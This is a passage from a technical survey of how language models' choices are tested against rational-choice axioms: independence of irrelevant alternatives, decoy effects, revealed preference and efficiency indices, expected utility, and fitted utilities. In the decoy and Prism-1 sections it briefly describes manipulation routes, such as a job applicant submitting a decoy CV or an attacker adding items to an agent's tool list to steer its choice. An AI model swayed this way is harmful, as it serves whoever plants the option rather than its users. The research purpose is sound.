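Under a random utility model with stable tastes, if the pair splits 60–40 and c gets 1%, the shift can be at most 0.025, for an index of 0.99. If the pair splits 98–2, c's 1% could halve the weaker option's share, for a shift of 0.69 and an index of 0.67. A low score would therefore rule out every such model if the pair is closely matched and c is hardly ever chosen, but it might not if the pair is lopsided. An average over both kinds of pair doesn't separate these cases, so a researcher would learn more by testing regularity directly.

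### Decoys

Marketers have long known how to make people violate regularity. They add a decoy, an option that is clearly worse than one of the existing options but not clearly worse than the other. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tried this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one prompt the model has to hire a nurse:

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
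|---|---|---|
| A | 3 years | 6 years |
| B | 6 years | 3 years |
| C (decoy) | 2 years | 5 years |

The prompt describes the two skills as equally important, so A and B are evenly matched. C is worse than A on both skills but has more experience of patient care than B. The *attraction effect* occurs if adding C makes the model more likely to choose A. Valkanova and Yordanov averaged over all six orders of the candidates and found the effect in all six occupations they tested with GPT-3.5 and in five of the six with GPT-4. The effect persisted when the prompt warned against decoys. They point out that a job applicant could exploit it by sending a second, slightly worse CV under another name.

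A chooser who compares ranks instead of amounts would behave like this. Without C, candidates A and B each rank first on one attribute and second on the other. When C is added, A's ranks stay the same, but B drops to third for patient care. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) develops a formal model in which such changes in rank produce the attraction effect.

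A candidate who was worst on both skills would give neither A nor B an advantage, and Valkanova and Yordanov found that such candidates had little influence. This seems to conflict with the low IIA scores in the portfolio experiment, where the third option is always worse than both others. The models and tasks differ, but the choice of measure could also explain much of the conflict. Valkanova and Yordanov measure changes in probability, so the fall from 99.8% to 98.2% that produces an IIA index of 0.24 would be a change of only 1.6 percentage points on their scale. If the measure does explain the conflict, the portfolio test uses one of the less influential kinds of third option, and a model could pass it and still be swayed by a decoy.

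In other experiments, adding a third option also changed models' choices, but not always in the same direction. Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, found both the attraction effect and its opposite, the repulsion effect, in several GPT models. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) reports that a decoy raised GPT-4o's rate of choosing option A from 15% to 38%, but lowered GPT-4o Mini's from 34% to 14%. GPT-4o Mini never chose the decoy, so option B must have gained what A lost (assuming that every answer was valid). Both models therefore violated regularity, GPT-4o in favor of A and GPT-4o Mini in favor of B.

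Decoys also work in more realistic settings. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) found that adding an inferior road, which few simulated travellers used, increased traffic on the better road. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, cite an earlier study by Bösch that found the decoy effect in agents operating graphical interfaces. Their own shopping experiment tested other kinds of influence and found that more reasoning made agents less likely to accept a preselected product but more likely to follow social cues, so it may not protect them from decoys.

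### Near-duplicates and long menus

Rajput and colleagues ran a version of the bus test on Jev. The model classified short texts, such as messages to a bank, and the researchers measured the odds between the correct label and the strongest wrong one before and after adding a paraphrase of the wrong label. The correct label's average probability started at 65.6%. Under IIA, it would fall to about 49%, but if Jev treated the paraphrase as the same option, it would stay at 65.6%. It fell to 64.0%, close to the sensible result of no change. The odds between the original two labels shifted by 0.365 on average, which would give an IIA index of 0.82, so Jev would score lower for behaving reasonably.

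The model's response to irrelevant labels is harder to defend. A news topic added to a list of banking requests got at most 0.1% of the probability, but the typical shift was still 0.20 to 0.23 after correction for noise. If the less likely of the two original labels had a probability of 5%, regularity would allow a shift of only about 0.02. The practical effect was modest. In the banking data, adding a label other than a paraphrase changed the top choice for 5–6% of texts, compared with 1% when the researchers repeated the same request.

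Longer menus produce larger shifts. When Rajput and colleagues added unrelated labels to bring the menu to 255 options, the typical shift reached 1.02 and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that as menus get longer, models increasingly favour options near the top and respond less to where the correct answer is.

Removing an option can also change the odds between the options that remain. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates this with a survey question about the importance of family. With "not at all important" on the list, a model might give "very important" 84% and "not very important" 7%. Without it, the figures might be 75% and 15%, even though the model had given the removed answer very little probability. The odds of "very important" against "not very important" fall from 12:1 to 5:1, for an IIA index of 0.59. Anyone who uses models to simulate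 survey respondents should therefore keep the list of answers fixed.

### Building IIA into a model

IIA has practical value even if rationality doesn't require it. *Prism-1* (Teng, Huang et al., 2026) describes systems in which a model picks a tool or a web page element from a list that other software assembles. An attacker who can add an item to the list may be able to change the choice among the existing items. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B on multiple-choice decisions, then tried ten irrelevant extra options on each question. For about 12% of questions, at least one of the ten moved the answer from one original option to another.

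The psychologist Duncan Luce proved in 1959 that if every option has a positive probability, independence of irrelevant alternatives holds exactly when each option has its own fixed score and its probability is proportional to that score. An ordinary prompt doesn't guarantee fixed scores, because the model reads the whole list before answering and a new option can change every logit.

Scoring each option separately solves the problem but sometimes lowers accuracy. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a yes-or-no question about each label, extra labels had almost no effect on the relative scores, but accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points. Teng and colleagues' system, Prism-1, fine-tunes a model to score each option without seeing the others. Its accuracy was 79.5% on Gemma and 78.0% on Qwen, compared with 80.4% and 77.9% for the same models fine-tuned on ordinary lists. Training therefore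 seems to prevent most of the loss in accuracy.

Teng and colleagues acknowledge that IIA may be the wrong requirement for near-duplicates. If two products each have a 50% chance of being chosen and the seller of one lists it twice, a system that satisfies IIA gives each listing a one-third chance. A shopping agent that chose according to these probabilities would buy from that seller two-thirds of the time.

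## Scores for choices from budgets: revealed preference and efficiency indices

All the scores so far are based on choices from menus. Economists also study choice by giving someone a fixed budget and asking how much of each good they would buy. A single purchase is informative because the buyer has turned down every other combination the same money could have bought.

### GARP and Afriat's theorem

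Suppose that on Monday apples cost $1 and pears cost $2, and a shopper spends $100 on 20 apples and 40 pears. On Tuesday apples cost $2 and pears cost $1, and she spends $100 on 40 apples and 20 pears. Each day she buys more of the pricier fruit, even though she could have bought the other day's basket for $80.

Here pₜ stands for the prices at purchase t, xₜ for the basket bought, and pₜ·xₛ for what basket xₛ would have cost at those prices.

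- xₜ is *directly revealed preferred* to xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, meaning that the buyer could afford xₛ when she chose xₜ. The preference is strict if xₛ would have cost less.
- xₜ is *indirectly revealed preferred* to xₛ if a chain of direct preferences connects them, such as xₜ over xᵣ and xᵣ over xₛ.

The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) requires that if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, directly or indirectly, then xₛ is not strictly directly revealed preferred to xₜ. The shopper violates GARP because each of her baskets is strictly revealed preferred to the other.

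GARP rules out cycles, as transitivity does, but it also assumes that more is better. Without that assumption, the shopper could be indifferent between the baskets and not care about the $20 she would have saved.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function is consistent with all of them. "Strictly increasing" is the assumption that more is better. Requiring the function to be concave adds nothing testable, because if any utility function for which more is better fits the purchases, a concave one does too.

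The theorem also gives a direct way to check the data. GARP holds exactly when there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ)

Here uₜ is the utility of basket t, and λₜ is roughly what an extra dollar was worth at that purchase. For the shopper, the inequalities are

u(Tuesday) ≤ u(Monday) − 20λ(Monday)
u(Monday) ≤ u(Tuesday) − 20λ(Tuesday)

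Each basket would need a lower utility than the other, which is impossible.

### Three measures of a violation

Economists use several indices to measure how badly a set of purchases violates GARP. The most popular is Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI). To compute it, they multiply every budget by a fraction e before deciding what the buyer could afford. With e = 0.9, the shopper's $100 counts as $90, which is still more than the $80 price of the other basket. With e = 0.8, the reduced budget equals the price of the other basket, so neither preference is strict and the violation disappears. The CCEI is the largest e that removes every violation, which is 0.8 here.

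The *money pump index*, which Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed in 2011, measures how much money a trader could extract from the buyer. On Monday the shopper paid $100 when Tuesday's basket cost $80, so having Monday's basket instead of Tuesday's was apparently worth at least $20 to her. On Tuesday the reverse swap was apparently worth at least $20. A trader who sold her both swaps would collect at least $40. As Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, explains, the index divides this profit by the total spending in the cycle:

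(20 + 20) / (100 + 100) = 0.2

The *Houtman–Maks index* is the largest share of purchases that satisfies GARP. Dropping either of the shopper's two purchases removes the inconsistency, so her index is 1/2. Some economists instead report the smallest number of purchases that must be dropped.

The table compares the shopper with a milder case and with an example from *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021). A higher score is better for the CCEI and the Houtman–Maks index, but worse for the money pump index.

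| Two purchases that violate GARP | Cost of the other basket, as a share of each budget | CCEI | Money pump | Houtman–Maks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fruit shopper | 80% and 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| A milder version | 99% and 99% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Echenique's example | 50% and 80% | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The Houtman–Maks index depends on how many decisions are inconsistent, not on how much money is at stake. The CCEI depends on the link in the cycle that is easiest to break, so the 50% in the last row has no effect on it. The money pump index adds up all the links.

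When there are several cycles, the CCEI depends on the one that needs the largest budget cut, while the money pump index is usually an average over all of them. The exact average can be hard to compute because no fast method is known and there can be many cycles. With 25 purchases, Kader counts about 1.2 trillion potential cycles of length ten alone. Kader instead estimates the average from random samples of cycles. On grocery data from 396 households, these estimates were close to those from an older shortcut that ignores cycles of more than four purchases. With only two goods, checking pairs of purchases is enough to detect any violation. The CCEI is much easier to compute, because a program can repeatedly try a value of e, check GARP, and halve the remaining range.

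### Problems with the CCEI

Economists often interpret a CCEI of 0.8 as meaning that the buyer wastes 20% of her income. Echenique objects that "waste" implies she could have got the same benefit for less money, and it is unclear what that benefit is. It can't be utility, because no utility function fits her purchases, but it might be the baskets themselves. If the fruit shopper had bought each basket on the other day, she would have paid $160 for both instead of $200, a saving of 20%. For two purchases, this saving is the money pump index. In Echenique's example it is 35%, even though the CCEI is also 0.8.

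A more careful interpretation is that, for some utility function, no basket the buyer could have bought with 80% of her budget or less was ever better than the one she chose. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends a version of this and finds no difficulty in interpreting the index. Echenique recommends similar wording, so the disagreement is mostly about the popular description. Still, the careful interpretation is a much weaker claim than that she loses a fifth of her income.

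Echenique also argues that a higher CCEI does not always mean more consistent choices. In Echenique's example, Alice and Bob each make ten purchases and have the same two moods. In one mood they spend 10% of their money on the first good and 90% on the second, and in the other they do the reverse. Alice is in the same mood for nine of her purchases, while Bob's mood changes every time. At the example's prices, both have a CCEI of 0.8. Their Houtman–Maks scores are 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob, because she becomes consistent after dropping one purchase and he has to drop five.

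In another of Echenique's examples, the person with less stable preferences has the higher CCEI. This example is less convincing because it depends on how one measures stability. Echenique uses the straight-line distance between the spending shares in the two moods. But each person spends almost nothing in one mood on the goods they buy in the other, so if we instead measure the share of spending that moves between goods, they are equally unstable.

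Equal differences in the CCEI may not represent equal differences in consistency. A rise from 0.50 to 0.55 and a rise from 0.80 to 0.85 can reflect very different changes in behaviour. This is a problem for studies of language models, which usually report a mean CCEI over many runs. The share of runs with no violations is easier to interpret.

Andrews warns that the CCEI can be 1 despite a GARP violation, which happens when there is an exact tie in cost. Suppose the fruit shopper has $110 on Tuesday and buys 40 apples and 30 pears. At Monday's prices this basket costs exactly $100, the same as Monday's basket, so Monday's basket is revealed preferred to it, though not strictly. Monday's basket would have cost $80 on Tuesday, so Tuesday's basket is strictly revealed preferred to Monday's. These choices violate GARP, but the CCEI is still 1 because shrinking the budgets even slightly makes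 Tuesday's basket unaffordable on Monday and breaks the cycle.

Andrews proposes drawing the prices at random from a continuous range, so that an exact tie like this one has probability zero. He proves that the CCEI then equals 1 only if GARP holds, provided that the buyer spends the whole budget and that each choice depends only on that purchase's prices and income. The last condition fails if the model can see its earlier answers, but an experimenter can meet it by starting a new session for every budget.

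The money pump index doesn't have this problem, since it is positive whenever GARP fails. In the example it is 30/210, or 0.14. But a small change in a basket can make it jump. If the shopper bought one more apple on Tuesday, that basket would cost $101 at Monday's prices, there would be no cycle, and the index would fall to 0. Andrews considers these jumps a drawback when the index is used as a penalty in training.

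### Would a random chooser pass?

Passing GARP means little if almost anyone would pass. A shopper who picks a random point on each of the two fruit budgets violates GARP only if she buys fewer than 33⅓ apples on Monday and fewer than 33⅓ pears on Tuesday. Each has a one-third chance, so she violates GARP one time in nine and passes 89% of the time.

In 1987, the economist Stephen Bronars proposed simulating many such shoppers on the budgets used in an experiment. The share who fail is the *power* of the test. More budgets usually raise it because they create more chances for a contradiction. In the 25-budget experiment on GPT-3.5 described below, 99.9% of simulated random shoppers failed.

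Adding goods has the opposite effect. Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that for a fixed number of budgets, the share of random choosers who pass GARP approaches 100% as the number of goods grows, as long as relative prices keep varying. In their simulations, with price variation similar to that in real grocery data, 95% of random choosers pass with 10 budgets and 11 goods. Reaching 95% takes 15 goods with 20 budgets and 20 goods with 50 budgets.

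This happens because a cycle needs at least one basket made up mostly of goods that were relatively cheap at some other purchase. Random spending often produces such a basket when there are two goods, but with twenty it is usually spread so widely that cheap and expensive goods average out. Choosing the budgets carefully reduces this problem. With 20 goods and 25 budgets, 60% of random choosers pass under one standard experimental design, compared with 99% under the grocery-like prices.

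The result also depends on how the random choices are drawn. Crawford and Tian's random chooser draws every possible division of the budget with equal probability. A program that put its whole budget on one good picked at random would keep producing cycles however many goods there were, because its spending would not average out across goods.

Andrews suggests that GARP may be a more demanding check on language models in "richer settings" than in the two-good experiments run so far. Crawford and Tian's results suggest enriching those settings with more budgets, which are easy to run on a model, rather than just more goods.

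With more budgets, people who are only slightly inconsistent are also less likely to satisfy GARP in all their choices. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026), which fine-tunes a forecasting model on GARP-consistent data, includes an experiment in which 154 people each faced 50 budgets. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP throughout. Pass rates from experiments with different numbers of budgets are therefore not comparable.

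Scoring better than a random chooser shows only that a model's choices have some pattern, not that they come from a stable utility function plus small errors. Testing that would require comparing the model with simulated choosers that make small errors, like those Chawla and colleagues used for transitivity.

### GPT-3.5 and the first budget experiment

Research of this kind on language models began with Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to divide 100 points between two goods, with prices that changed from task to task. A set of 25 tasks produced one CCEI score. There were four kinds of task:

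- **Risk:** two accounts with uncertain payouts.
- **Time:** a payment today and another in a month.
- **Social:** a payment to the decision maker and one to a stranger.
- **Food:** meat and tomatoes.

They ran 100 sets of each kind at temperature 0, for 10,000 decisions in total, and gave the same tasks to people from a representative US sample.

They also tried two variations with GPT-3.5 and with people. In the baseline, the prompt gave prices in the form "1 point = X units". One variation reversed this to "Y points = 1 unit", which left the budgets unchanged. The other replaced the free choice of an allocation with a list of 11 options. The table gives the mean CCEI:

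| Task | People, baseline | GPT-3.5, baseline | GPT-3.5, reversed prices | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Social | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the baseline, GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on every task, and between 81 and 95 of each 100 sets contained no violation. Raising the temperature to 0.5 or 1 made little difference to the scores, although the share of invalid answers rose to 9.8% at temperature 1. Telling the model to act as a person of a particular age, sex, education or ethnicity made no significant difference.

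A simple rule could also produce high scores. A program that always put 50 points on each good would satisfy GARP perfectly, because its choices would maximize a well-known utility function, the product of the two quantities. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 nearly always bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose, but the program would do the same, since 50 points buy less of a good when its price goes up. The utility functions they fitted to the choices are better evidence that GPT-3.5 did not use a fixed split, because they imply that it moved points towards the cheaper good.

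The results from the variations are more worrying. A buyer with stable preferences should buy the same number of apples whether a shop lists them at $2 each or at half an apple per dollar. GPT-3.5's scores fell under the variations, and by more than people's, which also fell in some tasks. When prices were reversed, as in the apple example, its purchases hardly responded to price in the risk and time tasks, and in the social task it tended to buy more of whatever had become more expensive.

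Chen and colleagues speculate that when the format was unfamiliar, GPT-3.5 fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50–50 split" for allocations and "all or nothing" for lists. Neither habit alone explains the lower scores, because a program that always split the points evenly would score 1, and so would one that always spent everything on the same good. The model must have also switched between rules or made other errors to produce violations.

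### Later models and assigned roles

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and social tasks with four newer models. In their baseline, the model answered one task at a time and could see its earlier answers. In one variation it received all 25 tasks in a single prompt, and in another it chose from a list of 21 allocations. They ran 100 sets per condition. Each cell gives the mean CCEI for risk, then for social tasks:

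| Model | Baseline | All tasks in one prompt | List of 21 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000, 0.994 | 0.999, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000, 0.999 | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.953, 0.968 | 0.841, 0.756 | 0.853, 0.936 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.980, 0.994 | 0.739, 0.889 | 0.902, 0.916 |

The two large models had almost perfect scores in every format. This suggests that a list of options doesn't in itself cause large violations, and that GPT-3.5's low scores with a list reflected a weakness of that model. The two small models still had this weakness, and it was usually worse when they made all 25 decisions at once.

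These results do not show that larger models have overcome their sensitivity to wording, because Wang and colleagues did not report a test of reversed prices. The models are also no longer new, since even DeepSeek-V3 dates from March 2025. Scores are already so close to 1 that the standard two-good task probably could not distinguish the strongest current models. Reversed prices, or a much longer series of budgets, would be a more useful test.

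Studies of assigned roles disagree. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, compared plain GPT with versions playing specialists such as a biotechnology expert or an economist, and found more GARP violations and lower CCEI scores among the specialists. Wang and colleagues gave their four models 14 personas, including occupations described by lists of typical job tasks, and found no significant effect in any of 112 comparisons. (The same personas often changed what the models did in games about sharing and cooperation.)

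Wang and colleagues' result is strong evidence that not every assigned role makes a model less consistent. The roles in Wen's experiment may still have had a real effect on the model, perhaps because of how the prompts described them. Running Wen's prompts on Wang and colleagues' models would help settle the question.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that results on GARP depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices. It also notes that the classical theory assumes a single agent facing explicit budgets. With a language model, the researcher has to decide which answers belong to the same agent. Andrews recommends fixing a role for each batch of questions and checking consistency only within that batch, since an economist and a biotechnologist may have different preferences.

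### Moral questions with a budget

Budget methods can also be used for questions that have nothing to do with shopping. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, asked 39 models how far they agreed with five statements, on a scale from 0 to 5. The statements were that it is morally acceptable to:

1. withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm;
2. let machines make moral decisions without human intervention if they are more efficient;
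3. use personal data without consent for the benefit of society;
4. accept some risk of harm to a few people in order to save many;
5. restrict individual autonomy to improve overall welfare.

Each model first answered freely. It then went through 160 rounds in which its answers had to satisfy a budget, such as

2q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅ = 12

where q₁ to q₅ are the five answers. In this round, one extra point of agreement with the first statement costs two points of agreement elsewhere. In other rounds, some answers count down from 5, so that disagreement uses up the budget instead. Because models often made arithmetic mistakes, Seror did not ask them to work out valid answers. Each prompt listed 100 randomly chosen combinations that met the constraint, and the model picked one.

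The assumption that more is better makes no sense for moral opinions, since a model may agree with a statement only up to a point. Seror therefore treats the model's unconstrained answers as its ideal and sets up every round so that the model cannot reach it. Answers closer to the ideal then count as better, as larger bundles of goods do in consumer choice.

A perfectly consistent model could still fail GARP in this experiment if its preferred combination was not among the 100 listed. Seror therefore compares each model's CCEI with those of 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same lists. A model passes at the 5% level if no more than 5% of the random choosers score as high as it does. A model that always answers "Option 1" counts as random, because the options are listed in random order.

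Seven models passed at the 5% level, two of them also at the 1% level. If all 39 had been choosing at random, about two would have passed at the 5% level, and the chance of seven or more passing would have been about 0.3% (assuming the models' results are independent). So some models almost certainly answered in a consistent pattern. But the other 32 did not do significantly better than chance at that level, and one or two of the seven may have been lucky. Seror emphasises that every provider had at least one model that passed, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a provider with several models has several chances to pass by luck.

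The scores were low. The lowest CCEI among the seven was 0.333, which guarantees only that some utility function rates the model's choices at least as highly as any combination costing a third of the budget or less. Seror warns that the short lists probably lower the scores and that the scores should not be taken as direct measures of consistency. A useful comparison would be a simulated chooser that has a stable utility function and picks from the same lists. If it also scored around 0.4, the models would look much more consistent than they do now.

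Seror also fitted a utility function to each of the seven models and found ideal answers near the middle of the scale, between about 2.2 and 3.1. Llama 3.2 (1B), however, gave 0 for all five statements when it answered freely. Seror suggests that the model may have been censoring itself in those answers. But partly random choices would also average out near the middle, and they seem at least as likely an explanation for such a small model.

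## Scores for the expected-utility axioms

A model whose purchases satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) may still treat probabilities strangely, because GARP requires only that some utility function fit the purchases. Expected utility theory also requires a gamble's utility to equal the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Researchers have checked language models against this rule by testing the independence and continuity axioms one at a time, and by fitting utilities to a model's choices and measuring how far each gamble's utility is from the weighted average. Economists have also tested beliefs and utilities together, though mostly in people.

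### Independence

The independence axiom requires a ranking of two options to survive when each is mixed with the same third gamble. Suppose someone can have $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000. Now combine each option with a 75% chance of getting nothing:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Before mixing | $3,000 for certain | 80% chance of $4,000 |
| After mixing | 25% chance of $3,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 |

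Many people take the safer option in the first row and the riskier one in the second. No utility function allows both choices. If nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies

u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000)

and the second implies

0.2u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000)

Multiplying the second line by 4 gives 0.8u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first.

People who switch may have a good reason. Someone who gambles on the $4,000 and loses knows they could have had $3,000 for certain, which may feel worse than just winning nothing. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that if an outcome includes what the other option would have paid, this pattern no longer violates independence. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) points to another explanation, from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who kept independence but dropped the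 assumption that people can compare any two options. A low independence score could therefore reflect incomplete preferences.

Tak and colleagues' independence score is the share of cases in which a model's ranking survives mixing. In one case the original options are $30 and $20, and the third outcome is $10. After mixing, the model chooses between

- a 67% chance of $30 and a 33% chance of $10
- a 67% chance of $20 and a 33% chance of $10

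This test is much easier than the $3,000 example. The first gamble has the same odds and a bigger top prize, so a model can choose correctly without weighing risk against reward. A person who switches in the $3,000 example would pass this test.

The instruction to maximise monetary gain makes the test even easier. In the $3,000 example, the riskier option has the higher average payout both before mixing ($3,200 against $3,000) and after mixing ($800 against $750). A model that follows the instruction will pick the riskier option both times and pass, even if it would have switched without the instruction. A high score therefore shows that the model can calculate and follow a goal, but reveals little about its own attitude to risk.

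Tak and colleagues give the instruction because they need to know the order of the options before they build the mixtures. That makes sense for continuity, which needs a better, a middle and a worse option. For independence, they could record which of two options the model prefers and then mix each with the same third option.

The chance level depends on how the score treats the answer "Indifferent". A model that picks at random among the three allowed answers would pass 78% of cases if only a full reversal counts as a violation, but 33% if any change of answer counts.

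### Continuity with gambles

Tak and colleagues test continuity by having the model choose between $20 for certain and a gamble that pays $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. They raise p from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points, which makes 21 prompts. The model should take the $20 when p is low, switch to the gamble once, and never switch back. Extra switches lower the score.

A program that flipped a coin for each prompt would get a perfect result, switching exactly once and in the right direction, about once in 100,000 attempts. But it would nearly always pass Buchanan and Foster's continuity test.

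But this test cannot detect a sudden jump in preference either, because someone who refuses the gamble unless p is exactly 100% switches only once and gets full marks. Someone whose liking for the gamble rose and fell smoothly as p increased could satisfy continuity but lose marks for switching several times. The score measures whether a better chance of the larger prize makes the gamble more attractive, which is closer to monotonicity than to continuity.

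A model told to maximise money should switch at 50%, but a single switch at 70% also passes. A model can therefore score well despite getting the arithmetic wrong, as long as its errors are consistent.

### The gain from reasoning

Tak and colleagues based their finding that reasoning raises axiom scores on Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models. They ran Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters with reasoning on and off, and compared the reasoning version of Olmo 3 (7B) with its ordinary chat version. They also tested Llama 3.1, which has no reasoning mode.

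Much of the gain from reasoning probably comes from better calculation, as another of their experiments suggests. They had models choose between a sure amount of $10 to $100 and a gamble worth 5% to 15% more or less than that on average, without telling them to maximise money. Many models without reasoning chose the gamble about equally often whether its average payoff was higher or lower than the sure amount. With reasoning, they switched sharply around the point where the two options had the same average value. Reasoning models also tended to maximise expected money by default, so the instruction to do so in the axiom tests probably makes little difference to them.

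Choosing well depends partly on calculating well, but calculating well did not make the models consistent in everything. Qwen3-4B with reasoning would pay an average of $7.89 for small items such as a mug or a notebook, but would sell the same items for an average of $5.17. A trader could sell it an item, buy it back at the lower price and make $2.72 on average each time. The axiom scores don't capture this inconsistency because they are based on choices between options, not on prices.

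*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* compares models' choices between gambles with the prices they give those gambles. Suppose a model chooses a safe gamble over a risky one, but prices the safe one at $4 and the risky one at $6. If those prices reflect its preferences, the preferences form a cycle: it prefers the safe gamble to the risky one, is indifferent between the risky one and $6, prefers $6 to $4, and is indifferent between $4 and the safe gamble. Four models were inconsistent in this way in 48.4% of cases at their lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at their highest.

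Axiom scores also depend on the model's state. Tak and colleagues made models act angry, fearful, sad or joyful by prompting them or changing their internal activations. The scores fell, and stronger treatments lowered them further.

### Fitting utilities to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues estimated models' utilities for states of the world, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, from the models' choices between them. They did not tell the models what to prefer.

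They assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μₓ and variance σₓ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If x has a mean one unit higher than y and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. This is a random utility model like softmax, but with normal shocks instead of Gumbel ones and a separate variance for each outcome.

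Their 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to test in full. The researchers started with a random selection of pairs, fitted the utilities, and then repeatedly added pairs whose outcomes had close utilities and few previous comparisons. They measured the fit by how often the language model preferred the outcome with the higher mean utility. This accuracy rose with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

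They also calculated the probability of a cycle in random triads, which fell below 1% for the largest models. Random choices would form a cycle 25% of the time. However, if the calculation uses choice probabilities, as the description suggests, the fall partly reflects how decisive the models were, meaning how often they gave the same answer to the same pair. Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. If it makes each of these choices 60% of the time, sampling one answer per pair will produce a cycle 24% of the time. If it makes each choice 99% of the time, that drops to 1%. The model's majority choices contain no cycle in either case. Since larger models were also more decisive, their lower cycle rates don't necessarily mean that their rankings were more consistent.

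### Comparing a gamble with its average

If a model maximises expected utility, the utility of a gamble L should be the average utility of its outcomes:

U(L) = Σ P(o) × U(o)

Mazeika and colleagues estimated U(L) from choices between gambles and other options, just as they did for ordinary outcomes. They calculated the average absolute difference between the two sides of this equation. For example, if $100 has a utility of 1.2 and $0 has a utility of −0.8, an even chance of either should have a utility of 0.2. If the gamble's fitted utility is 0.5, the error is 0.3.

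The error fell as models became more capable, and it also fell for gambles with no stated probabilities. For instance, the utility of a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election should equal the average utility of victories by the possible Democratic candidates, weighted by each one's chances. For these implicit gambles, the correlation between MMLU score and error was −0.68. Errors on them could come from the model's beliefs about who will win as well as from its utilities.

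One problem is that even a perfect expected-utility maximiser could have a large error. Suppose someone assigns a utility of 0 to getting nothing, 9 to a bicycle and 10 to a car. An even chance of a car or nothing is worth 5 to her, so she ranks the options as car, bicycle, gamble, nothing. If she always picks the option she ranks higher, her choices reveal this order but not how far apart the utilities are. A fit that gave the four options utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 would predict every choice. But the gamble's fitted utility would be 1, while the average of the fitted utilities for the car and nothing would be 1.5, so the error would be 0.5.

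Noisy choices contain some information about the gaps, so this problem should be worst for the models whose choices are least noisy. Those were the larger models, which had smaller errors, so the problem probably doesn't explain the trend. A model could also do well on even gambles just by placing any mixture of a good and a bad outcome halfway between the two. Gambles with the same outcomes at different odds are more informative because this method would fail on them.

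A separate experiment on planning provides some evidence that probabilities affect the models' utilities. The researchers wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. One starting situation might have a 70% chance of leading to the good ending and the other only 20%. In larger models, the utility of each starting situation more closely matched the average utility of its possible endings, weighted by probability. The match became much worse when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by making hard work reduce the chance of a promotion. This means that the method doesn't produce a close match for every set of probabilities. It also suggests that the models relied partly on what usually happens in the world, because a model that used only the stated probabilities would have matched them in both versions.

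The fitted utilities also predicted some answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

### The evidence against coherent utilities

Ajayi and colleagues argue that fitting a utility to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. Their ladder test, which produced the low monotonicity scores for GPT-5.4, uses statements from *Utility Engineering*. Across all 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the seven-step sequences passed, but when models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

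The last column shows how many sequences had a statistically significant upward trend:

| Model | Direct comparisons correct | Sequences that never fall | Sequences with an upward trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| GLM-4.5, reasoning | 97.5% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| GLM-4.5 | 98.6% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
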